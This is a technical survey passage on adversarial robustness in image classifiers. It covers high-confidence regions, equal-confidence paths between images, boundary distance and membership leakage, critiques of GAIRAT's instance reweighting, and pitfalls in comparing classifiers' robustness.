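Persistence describes an input's surroundings, but a region can also extend a long way in directions that random noise barely covers. One sign of this is that classifiers can give confident labels to images that people can't recognise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images using gradient ascent on the pixels and an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters images at random and keeps the ones with the highest confidence. Networks trained on ImageNet or MNIST labelled the images with 99.99% confidence.

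Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, started from random noise and took 100 gradient steps toward each class in turn, using networks from Mądry's group. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting images reached 100% confidence for all ten classes. This happened even with the adversarially trained networks, although a few of the digits produced with these networks were almost recognisable.

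The structure of ReLU networks explains this behavior. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. A ReLU network's logits are linear within each of a finite number of regions, and as $\alpha$ grows, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others increases without limit, and the confidence in that class approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical weights in that final region.

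Real pixel values can't grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it. They scaled up images of random noise until an ordinary network gave some class a confidence of 99.9%, which took a median factor of 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. More than 98% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95%. (At a factor of 8, clipping sets about seven in every eight pixel values to the maximum, so these are nearly blank images.)

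Training can reduce high confidence on noise within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence to noise images and to everything within 0.3 of them in the maximum norm. PGD within that distance raised the average confidence on noise to 1.000 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only to 0.112 for the network trained this way, which lost no test accuracy. Scaling the input far enough still produced high confidence, as the theorem requires. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) prevents this by adding an extra class whose score exceeds those of the original classes when the input is far from the training data.

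None of these experiments shows that a confidently classified but meaningless image belongs to the same high-confidence region as a natural one. Such a region is a connected set, and the noise that a network labels "lion" could be in a different region from every photograph of a lion. Showing that the noise and a photograph share a region requires finding a path between them along which the network's confidence in "lion" stays high.

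### Paths of equal confidence

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already reported that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. The logits are computed from those activations, so the label and confidence stay the same. The researchers call this excessive invariance and attribute it partly to the cross-entropy loss.

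Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks adversarially trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than ordinary networks to changes that alter an image's true class but not the network's prediction. A large boundary distance is therefore not always good, since it may mean that the network assigns the class to images that belong to other classes.

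Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, follow such changes step by step. They start from a source image, such as a goose, and move toward a target image from another class, such as a terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high. Each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the difference $\Delta x$ between the target and the current image, and the gradient $g$ of the cross-entropy loss for "goose".
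2. Remove the part of $\Delta x$ that lies along the gradient, and take a step along what remains:

$$\eta\left(\Delta x - \frac{g\cdot\Delta x}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

3. Add a small step against the gradient, which raises the confidence again if the first step lowered it.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than a set amount below its starting value.

This search moves perpendicular to the gradient, so a short step leaves the confidence almost unchanged, whereas an adversarial search moves along the gradient, where confidence changes fastest. An image with 3,072 pixel values has one gradient direction and 3,071 independent directions perpendicular to it, so this search has many directions in which it can approach the target.

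If the linear classifier labels an image B with a confidence of 0.99, moving every pixel by 0.06 in the direction that favours A raises the margin from −4.595 to 4.595. The image still looks much the same, but it is now labelled A with a confidence of 0.99. The original 0.99 input also has a margin of 4.595, as does every point on the straight line between the two. Since this works for any such image, the high-confidence region reaches across the whole space of images, even though its nearest exit is only 1.66 away.

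Balasubramanian and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They tested two designs, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and DeiT-S (a transformer), on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. The table gives the typical difference per pixel value between the final image and its target. It also gives the average confidence in the source class along the straight line from the source to the final image, and over triangles with the source and two final images as corners.

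| Network | Difference from target | Confidence at source | Along the line | Over the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

On the ordinary ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by about 2/255, which is hard to see, but the network still gave them the source's label. Confidence usually stayed high along the straight line from the source to the final image, even though the search could take a curved path. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare the region to a star, with the source at its centre and a long arm toward each target. They suggest there could be as many arms as there are images in the other classes, though they tried only five targets for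 each source.

The triangles show how much of the space between the arms belongs to the region. On the ordinary ResNet-50, 51% of the sampled points had a confidence within 0.1 of the source's, and allowing a drop of 0.3 raised this only to 54%. Nearly every point was therefore either well inside the region or well outside it. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the shares were 79% and 88%. The effect of that training seems to extend much farther than the changes it used, which were at most 4/255 per pixel.

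The arms also end abruptly, with confidence falling quickly if the image moved even slightly past the end point along the same line. So an image at the tip of an arm can be just inside the edge of a region that stretches back to a photograph of something else.

Ordinary targeted attacks gave a different result. Balasubramanian and colleagues altered 1,000 images so that the classifier gave them the label of a chosen image from another class, then drew a straight line from each altered image to the chosen one. The median confidence was high at both ends but fell almost to zero in between. These adversarial images may lie in separate pockets, although a curved path could still avoid the gap.

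### Telling a small region from a large one with a near exit

Suppose two inputs are both 0.1 from the nearest boundary, and a search with equal steps needs the same number of steps to move each out of its class. One lies beside a single flat boundary, and the other is at the centre of a ball-shaped region. With 3,072 pixels, their persistence would be 0.19 and 0.0018. Boundary distance and persistence together can distinguish a large region whose boundary is close to the input on one side from a small region, but neither measure can do this alone. A minimum-norm attack gives an estimate of the distance, and noisy copies of the input give the persistence, both on the same pixel scale.

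With many classes, the ratio for a large region will be below 1.91, so the experimenter needs a reference ratio for comparison. A linear classifier trained on the same images can provide one, as the single-layer networks did for MNIST. The attack should also be untargeted. If the attack overestimates the distance, the ratio is too low and the region looks smaller than it is.

Bell and colleagues define persistence by whether noisy copies keep the label. To measure the high-confidence region instead, one can count only the copies that keep the label with a confidence of at least 0.9, and replace the distance to the boundary with the distance to that threshold. For the input that the linear classifier labels with 0.99 confidence, this lowers the distance from 1.66 to 0.87 and the persistence from 3.16 to 1.65, while the ratio of persistence to distance stays at 1.91. Both noise levels would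 still destroy a real picture, so measurements on real images should stop at a stated noise limit, and any input that reaches it should count as a censored run.

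## Training examples, unseen examples and weighting by step count

Training lowers the loss on the training images, so these images may end up farther from the decision boundary than unseen images. If so, boundary distance could reveal whether an image was in the training set, which is a privacy risk. Researchers have also used step counts during training to decide which images should influence the classifier most.

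### How fitting can enlarge the distance

The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so even at a confidence of 0.99, another training step can lower it by raising the logit margin. Scaling up all the logits would raise the margin without moving the decision boundary. To move the boundary away from one image, training has to use something that distinguishes that image from the others.

Suppose the linear classifier's 0.99 input is a training image containing a pattern of Euclidean length 5 that is at right angles to the weights and to every other image. Training adds 0.1 times this pattern to the weights. The image's margin rises by $0.1 \times 5^2 = 2.5$, to 7.095, while the length of the weights rises only from 2.77 to 2.82, so the image's distance to the boundary grows from 1.66 to 2.52. An unseen image that also had a margin of 4.595 keeps that margin, and its distance falls slightly,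 from 1.66 to 1.63.

If training does the same for 100 images, each with its own pattern, the length of the weights rises to 5.72. The training images are then 1.24 from the boundary, and the unseen image is 0.80 from it. Memorising has brought both closer than they were at the start, but the training images are still about 1.5 times as far away as the unseen one. A fair comparison therefore has to measure both groups on the same network at the same stage of training.

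A linear classifier with 3,072 weights can't memorise 50,000 images in this way. Deep networks often have millions of weights and can come much closer.

### Measured differences between training and unseen inputs

*Membership inference* means working out whether a given input was in a classifier's training data. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2021) found that training inputs tend to lie farther from the decision boundary than unseen ones. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2021) measured how reliably an input keeps its predicted label when the input is changed, and separated training inputs from unseen ones about as well as earlier methods that used the classifier's confidence. *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage* (Del Grosso et al., 2022) used the size of the change needed to produce an adversarial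 input, and matched or beat earlier methods.

Part of any such difference comes from accuracy alone. If a network labels all its training images correctly but only 80% of unseen ones, then on an equal mixture of the two, guessing that correctly labelled images are training images and the rest are unseen is right 60% of the time, without using distance. This baseline is 50% plus half the gap between training and test accuracy, and distance is informative only if guesses based on it are right more often. Recording a distance of 0 for misclassified images would also lower the average for unseen images, so it helps to compare correctly labelled images separately.

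Overfitting matters because the baseline falls to 50% when the two accuracies are equal. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only two kinds of defence worked against all their tests: a strong penalty on large weights, and differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the network. Both make it harder for the network to memorise individual images.

Adversarial training can widen the gap too. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* tracks the step counts of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images while a network trains on adversarial inputs. Each search took 10 steps of 2/255 within a range of 8/255. The mean and median counts rose during training, with a sudden jump when the researchers reduced the learning rate after 30 epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.)

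Meanwhile, test images became easier to move out of their class. Zhang and colleagues didn't publish step counts for these images, but they measured the share that a network still labelled correctly after a 20-step PGD attack. On a larger network, this share peaked at 52.0% around epoch 60 and fell to 46.7% at epoch 120. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, going from 86.9% to 86.6%. Researchers call this decline in accuracy under attack *robust overfitting*, and it also occurred on the network whose step counts had risen.

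Zhang and colleagues also measured the length of the loss gradient at test images just past the boundary. It jumped whenever the learning rate fell, and they interpret this as the boundary becoming more twisted. A steeper slope could explain the loss of resistance without any twisting, because the same margin then corresponds to a shorter distance.

### Images that are hard to move on several networks

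Some images in a dataset are much harder to move out of their class than others. If this depended only on the network, an image that is hard to move on one network would be no more likely than any other to be hard to move on another network.

Pestana, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* with photographs from Flickr. They downloaded about a million, kept the 434,337 that three ImageNet networks all labelled correctly, and attacked each with PGD, allowing changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. Only 15,554 photographs, or 3.6%, kept their label on all three networks. These photographs were spread unevenly over the thousand classes, and 396 classes had none.

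The researchers then tested 5,000 of these photographs on other networks. On four networks that were not used to select the photographs, between 41% and 58% kept the correct label under the same attack, compared with 0% of a comparison group from the same collection on all four. Some of the resistance therefore comes from the image, or at least from features that many networks use in similar ways.

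Texture may be one reason some photographs are resistant. A program that used only simple texture measurements could tell resistant photographs from others with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained for the same task reached 88.6%. Photographs whose neighbouring pixels differed strongly were more likely to be easy to move.

Some of these images may look resistant only because the search failed. Pestana's group also ran DDN, which can enlarge its change to the image until the label changes. On ResNet-50, all the selected photographs kept their label after 20, 40 and 60 iterations, although the radius could have grown to more than 18 by then. On MobileNet, 73.4% of the comparison photographs kept their label under DDN even though PGD had changed the label of every one, so the DDN runs there were clearly unreliable. The PGD result may also be affected if the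 three networks were so confident in the selected photographs that the loss gradient vanished. The gap between the two highest logits was often no larger for the resistant photographs than for others, which counts against this explanation, but a search using the logit margin would settle it.

Similar classes also lie closer together. Zhang and colleagues plotted the logits of 1,000 training images from each CIFAR-10 class and coloured each point by its step count. Images with low step counts were mostly near the other class. The network separated cats from dogs less cleanly than cats from ships.

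### Mistakes that a tiny change corrects

A natural image can also lie just on the wrong side of the boundary. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) call a misclassified image a *natural adversarial* image if an imperceptible change corrects its label. They trained 40 networks on photographs of faces, each to recognise one attribute, such as "smiling" or "young". They moved each of 1,000 training images along a gradient direction until its label flipped, accepting only changes that were nearly invisible according to a measure of visual similarity.

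Such a change could correct nearly 73% of the mistakes. The 1,000 images and 40 attributes give 40,000 predictions, and the reported totals imply about 3,800 mistakes, of which 2,753 were correctable. The same search reversed 13,268 correct predictions, or about 37% of them. Mistakes were therefore about twice as likely as correct predictions to lie within a tiny change of the boundary, even though all the images came from the training set.

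One might expect a little more training to correct these mistakes. Rozsa's group compared the networks after two epochs with the same networks at the end of training:

| What became of the correctable mistakes found after two epochs | Number |
|---|---|
| Still wrong, and still correctable by a tiny change | 1,639 |
| Correct by the end of training | 1,048 |
| Still wrong, but no longer correctable by a tiny change | 231 |
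| Total | 2,918 |

More than half stayed just on the wrong side of the boundary. Rozsa and colleagues found this surprising, since a small adjustment to the weights should have been enough to correct them. But an adjustment that corrects one image also moves the boundary for its neighbours, and may cause some of them to be misclassified. Some labels may also be wrong, especially for attributes that are partly a matter of opinion, such as "attractive" or "big nose". So we can't tell from an image's closeness to the boundary whether training on it more would help.

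### Giving more weight to images with low counts

In ordinary adversarial training, a network learns from an altered version of each training image, and every image counts equally. Zhang and colleagues found that even large networks couldn't fit all the altered images within 100 epochs. They concluded that a network's limited capacity should go to images near the decision boundary. Their method, geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), therefore gives less weight to images far from the boundary.

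GAIRAT uses the step count $\kappa$ as a stand-in for boundary distance. This is the number of correctly labelled iterates in a PGD search of $K$ steps, usually 10, and it normally equals the least number of steps to misclassification. The weight of the image is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the weight falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the count rises. The experimenter chooses $\lambda$, and a lower value concentrates the weight on images with lower counts. For $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, an image with a count of 2 has

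$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh(3)}{2} = 0.9975$$

and an image with a count of 8 has

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh(-3)}{2} = 0.0025$$

The first image therefore has about 400 times the influence of the second, although its count is only four times lower.

| Step count | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, $\lambda = 0$ | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |
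| Weight, $\lambda = -1$ | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.000006 |

The program then divides each weight by the total for the batch, the group of images it processes together. For example, a batch of ten images might have two with a count of 2 and eight that reach the limit of 10. With $\lambda = 0$, the two images near the boundary get 99.98% of the total weight, and the other eight get 0.02%. Without weighting, the eight would get 80%.

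Early in training, the boundary is still in the wrong place, so the step counts are not very informative. GAIRAT therefore gives every image a weight of 1 during an initial *burn-in period*, which lasted for 60 of the 120 epochs in the main experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that a shorter burn-in made the classifier more resistant to PGD but slightly less accurate on unaltered images.

### The reported gains

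On CIFAR-10, with a wide network of 32 layers and changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, GAIRAT raised the share of test images still classified correctly under 20-step PGD from 46.7% to 53.8% at the end of training, and from 52.0% to 57.8% at the best point in training. These are medians over five runs. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about one percentage point. GAIRAT also reduced robust overfitting, since resistance was lower on training images and higher on test images than with equal weights.

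GAIRAT's advantage over ordinary adversarial training fell from 7.0 points to 4.2 when Zhang's group used a stronger version of PGD, with 40 steps from each of five random starts. At the end of training, the stronger attack lowered the share of test images classified correctly by 0.7 points, to 46.1%, for ordinary adversarial training and by 3.4 points, to 50.3%, for GAIRAT. In another experiment, the researchers added 500,000 extra images and modified their method to also use Carlini and Wagner's attack. Under AutoAttack, the resulting network classified 59.64% of test images correctly, compared with 59.53% for the existing method they had built on.

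### What happened when others tested it

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, changed PGD only by multiplying the network's logits by 10 before the softmax step during the search. This leaves every predicted label unchanged, but GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from the reported 53.8% to 43.9%.

Wang and colleagues later trained their own networks of the same size and attacked them in other ways. The table combines the three sets of tests, but the networks differ between papers, so it is best to compare the two methods within each row.

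| Attack | Tested by | Ordinary adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | Zhang and colleagues | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| PGD, five starts of 40 steps | Zhang and colleagues | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logits × 10 | Hitaj and colleagues | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| PGD, five starts of 40 steps, logits × 10 | Hitaj and colleagues | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Wang and colleagues | 49.4% | 58.7% |
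| Carlini and Wagner's loss | Wang and colleagues | 53.4% | 45.6% |
| AutoAttack | Wang and colleagues | 48.5% | 40.3% |

GAIRAT does better than ordinary adversarial training only against standard PGD, the attack it trains with. Under the strongest attack on each network in the first four rows, ordinary adversarial training keeps 46.1% accuracy and GAIRAT keeps 43.3%.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient masking. They note that taking more steps doesn't expose it, since even 200 small steps of ordinary PGD barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy. Multiplying the logits helped the search against GAIRAT but hindered it against ordinary adversarial training. The formula for the loss gradient may explain this difference.

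PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so larger logits can't help by making the gradient longer. But they can change its direction, because the gradient weights each wrong class's slope by that class's probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1, the closest wrong class 0.8, and the other eight classes 0. The closest wrong class then has only 22% of the probability that belongs to wrong classes, so most of the gradient's weight goes to classes that are farther away. When the logits are multiplied by 10, its share rises to 99.7%, and the search moves almost directly toward the nearest boundary.

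This would explain the result if GAIRAT's logits are close together, which is plausible for a network that gives most images almost no weight in training. Hitaj's group didn't report the logits. On a network with larger margins, the same multiplication causes saturation instead. For example, a margin of 2 becomes 20, which is large enough for rounding to erase the gradient.

### Whether the count or the weighting is at fault

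*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2, which corresponds to a step count of 6 or more when $\lambda = 0$. The network therefore learns very little from most of its training images, and a high step count shows only that their predictions were hard to change with one particular search.

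Which images are easy to move may depend on the attack. Gao's group ranked the 50,000 training images by vulnerability to PGD, and again by vulnerability to Carlini and Wagner's attack. The 10,000 most vulnerable images differed between the two rankings. GAIRAT still did badly against Carlini and Wagner's attack even after training with it.

Gao and colleagues proposed a method that weights the natural and altered versions of each image against each other, so that no image drops out of training. An 18-layer network trained this way correctly classified 50.5% of test images under Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 49.7% for ordinary adversarial training and 45.8% for GAIRAT. Under AutoAttack, the strongest test, the figures were 48.60%, 48.57% and 32.57%. The method therefore removed GAIRAT's weakness, but under AutoAttack it gained almost nothing over weighting all images equally,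 as ordinary adversarial training does.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT defends well against PGD but less well against some other attacks, and they suggest training with more kinds of attack. Bo Han and Gang Niu, who co-wrote the GAIRAT paper, also co-wrote the critical papers by Gao's and Wang's groups.

### Replacing the count with a probability margin

Wang and colleagues blame the step count. Ordinary PGD failed to move one image to another class in 50 steps, but a better search did so in about 15. GAIRAT would have treated that image as safe. They also compared step counts with the network's probabilities on the training images, and found that the probabilities differed little between images with counts of 7 and 9.

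Their replacement is the *probabilistic margin*, the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. They define three versions:

- the margin of the natural image;
- the margin of the altered image at the end of a PGD search;
- the drop in the true class's probability from the natural image to an altered one.

Wang's group describes all three as independent of the search path. This is true of the first, which needs no search. The second depends on where PGD ends, so a stalled search can still make an image look safe. The group used the second in its main experiments because it gave slightly better results.

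The weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(\text{margin} - \beta)}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight falls and $\beta$ sets where. Like GAIRAT, the method has a burn-in period, here 74 epochs.

Wang and colleagues combined these weights with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, which trains the network to label the natural image correctly and to give the altered image similar probabilities. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

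| Data and network | Ordinary | Ordinary, with margins | TRADES | TRADES, with margins | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 44.9% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 50.6% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers, wide | 48.5% | 47.1% | 53.4% | 53.9% | 40.3% |
| SVHN, 18 layers | 46.6% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 49.1% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 24.8% | 22.4% | 24.9% | 24.8% | 17.5% |

Weighting by margin always did better than GAIRAT, but not always better than equal weights. It lowered accuracy in all four cases when added to ordinary adversarial training. With TRADES, it raised accuracy by 2.5 and 3.4 points in two cases and made little difference in the other two.

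The weights may explain part of this. For ordinary adversarial training, $\gamma$ was 10 and $\beta$ was −0.5, so an image with a margin of −0.6 had about 2,200 times the weight of one with a margin of 0.3. For TRADES, $\gamma$ was 2 and $\beta$ was 0, so the weights of the same two images differed by a factor of 2.2, and no two weights could differ by more than a factor of 7.4. The weights also applied only to the part of the TRADES loss that compares the natural and altered images. The part for classifying natural images still gave every image full weight. In a separate test with TRADES, a weight function that gave some images no weight at all reached 43.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.1% for equal weights.

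Wang's group also compared the count and the margin by using each to weight images in the same kinds of adversarial training. The margin did better by 0.7 to 7.9 points under AutoAttack. But they used GAIRAT's weight function for the count and their own for the margin, so the comparison changed both the measure and the weight function. A test of the measures alone would rank the training images by each measure and give images of the same rank the same weight. It could also include the logit margin, which reached 49.2% when Wang and colleagues tried it with TRADES, between the 48.1% for equal weights and the 50.6% for the probabilistic margin.

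## Comparing one classifier with another

The ranking of GAIRAT and ordinary adversarial training reversed when the attack changed. A ranking can also depend on which images the experimenter uses, how they treat images a classifier gets wrong, and how they combine the distances into one number.

### The same images at the same scale

Some images are much harder to move than others, so both classifiers should be tested on the same ones. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that Swin-L, a public adversarially trained ImageNet network, correctly labelled 59.6% of 10,000 images under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives 62.3% for what appears to be the same network, on a sample of 1,000 images.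 The typical sampling error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the gap. But a rival network that scored 61% would rank above Swin-L by the first figure and below it by the second.

A comparison needs to state how it treats images that a classifier mislabels before any attack. Suppose network A labels 90 of 100 images correctly and still labels 45 of those correctly after an attack, while network B starts with 60 and keeps 42. A scores higher (45% to 42%) if the initial mistakes count as failures, but B scores higher (70% to 50%) if they are left out. The second result may mislead, because the 60 images that B labels correctly at the start are probably the easier ones.

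In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks on 1,000 randomly drawn images, leaving out each network's own mistakes. A network with 57% accuracy and one with 83% were therefore measured on different sets of images. The researchers repeated the comparison on the 327 images that all 18 networks labelled correctly, and found the same trend. A shared set removes the mismatch, but it contains only images that even the weakest network labels correctly. It is therefore best to report results on both the shared set and all images, counting mistakes in the latter as a distance of 0.

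Distances also need a common scale. Some networks expect pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1, and the wider range doubles every distance. For the same change to each pixel value, Euclidean distance also grows with image size. Su and colleagues divided Euclidean distances by the number of pixels, which overcorrects. If every pixel value changes by 1/255, the Euclidean distance is 1.52 for a colour image 224 pixels a side and 2.03 for one 299 pixels a side. Dividing by the number of pixels makes the second change look 25% smaller than the first, while dividing by the square root of that number would make them equal.

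### Median distance and accuracy within a fixed budget

Most published comparisons give the accuracy at one *budget* $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make. If $d(x)$ is the boundary distance of an image, and 0 for an image the classifier mislabels, then

$$\text{accuracy at } \varepsilon = \text{share of images with } d(x) > \varepsilon$$

Plotting this share against $\varepsilon$ gives a *robustness curve*. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) defines the curve using the error rate instead. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls as the budget grows. The median distance is the budget at which it reaches 50%. An accuracy of 60% at 4/255 therefore shows that the median is above 4/255, but doesn't show how far above.

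The measures can disagree, as in this invented example of two networks. For each network, the table gives the distance from the same ten images to another class, in units of 1/255 under the maximum norm.

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0, 1, 1, 3, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy at 2/255 | 70% | 90% |
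| Accuracy at 4/255 | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 60% | 0% |
| Median distance | 9 | 6 |

Q is far better at 4/255, but P is far better at 8/255 and by the median. P has three correctly labelled images very close to the boundary, which the median does not show. The better choice therefore depends on how large a change an attacker could make. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend comparing whole curves for this kind of reason, as do Scionis and colleagues. Attacks give only upper limits on distance, so the true curve lies on or below the measured one.

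A fixed budget can also be too large to show differences between the networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all the networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. The researchers chose a weaker attack for their main results. Using a smaller budget, or comparing the distances themselves, would separate such networks without weakening the search.

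### When equal step counts hide different distances

Rescaling a classifier's scores can change its step counts without moving its boundaries, as earlier examples showed. The table shows the effect of multiplying the linear classifier's scores by ten for an input whose logit margin rises from 1.0 to 10.

| | Original scores | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Euclidean boundary distance | 0.36 | 0.36 |
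| Sign steps of 1/255 to a new label | 2 | 2 |
| Raw cross-entropy steps, step size 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Raw logit-margin steps, step size 0.01 | 14 | 2 |

The second classifier's prediction looks 32 times as hard to change when measured with raw cross-entropy steps, because saturation shrinks the gradient. Raw steps on the logit margin make it look seven times as easy to change, because the margin's gradient is ten times as long, so each step goes ten times as far. Only the equal-length steps give the same comparison as the distance to another class.

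Two classifiers can also need the same number of steps but move the image different distances, because their gradients differ in length. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues summed the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries for Swin-B networks. The average total was 3,892 for an ordinary network and 37 for an adversarially trained one. If the two gradients are spread over the pixels in similar ways, a raw step on the ordinary network is about a hundred times as long. Five raw steps could then move an image about a hundred times as far on the ordinary network as on the adversarially trained one.

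Their figures also appear to show saturation. Ten steps of PGD failed on 0.25% of images for an ordinary ResNet-50, although AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. The average gradient total was 0.03 on the images where PGD failed and 3,021 on the rest. PGD probably failed on those few images because it had almost no gradient to follow.

Requiring a fixed logit margin in the new class causes a similar error. Su and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack with $\kappa = 40$, which requires a margin of 40, and it almost never succeeded against the small network MobileNet-0.50-160, even though that network was one of the most vulnerable of the 18 when measured by distance. Its logits apparently cover a narrower range, so a margin of 40 is harder to reach however close the boundary is.

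### Accuracy and distance in 18 older networks

Su and colleagues studied networks from 2012 to 2017, all with ordinary training. For each one, they searched for the smallest maximum-norm change that gave an image a randomly chosen label, using repeated sign steps. Among the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and distance, they fitted

$$\text{distance} = 0.029\,\ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) + 0.062$$

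The formula gives a distance of 0.038 for AlexNet, which has 56.9% accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has 82.7%. Halving the error rate lowers the distance by 0.02. Su and colleagues concluded that designers who pursue accuracy alone give up robustness, and that a network's design affects robustness more than its size does.

The formula is based on only six networks, which the researchers picked because no other network beat them on both measures. Less accurate networks didn't always have longer distances. MobileNet-0.50-160, at 59.1% accuracy, was only slightly more accurate than AlexNet but much easier to fool. The networks also took images of different sizes, and larger images tend to have shorter distances under the maximum norm. The trend can't continue at higher accuracies, because the formula gives a distance of zero at 88%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists an ordinary ImageNet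 network with 91.0%.

### How much training changes the distance

The training method has a much larger effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared three ways of training Swin-B on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at different budgets.

| Training | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
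| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The ordinary network's median distance is therefore at most 1/255. The other two medians are above 4/255, unless AutoAttack missed many shorter changes. Both methods seem to have moved the boundary at least four times as far from a typical image, while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by six or seven points.

Unlike adversarial training, the gradient penalty uses natural images only. Because the sum of the gradient's absolute entries determines the effect of a small sign step, the researchers added that sum to the training loss:

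$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is 4/255, and $\sigma$ is 0.225, the number the program divides the pixel values by before they enter the network. Training this way took 63% as long per batch as adversarial training.

Earlier attempts at such a penalty had worked poorly on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced this to the ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly, so the gradient can be small at an image but large nearby. A ResNet-50 with ReLUs trained with the penalty lost accuracy on unaltered images and gained hardly any resistance. When they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training.

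Two pieces of evidence suggest that the penalty did more than cause gradient masking, which is a risk when a penalty shrinks gradients. The evaluation included AutoAttack, which uses several losses and includes an attack that needs no gradients, and accuracy under 100-step PGD fell smoothly toward zero as the budget grew. At budgets up to 32/255, the penalised network's accuracy stayed within ten points of the adversarially trained network's.

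### Current rankings

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and counts initial mistakes as failures. In late 2020, its CIFAR-10 list for changes of up to 8/255 had a leader with 65.9%. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.0%, and a network with ordinary training had 0.0%. Bunzel recorded the leaders as of July 2026:

| Data | Norm and budget | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
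|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
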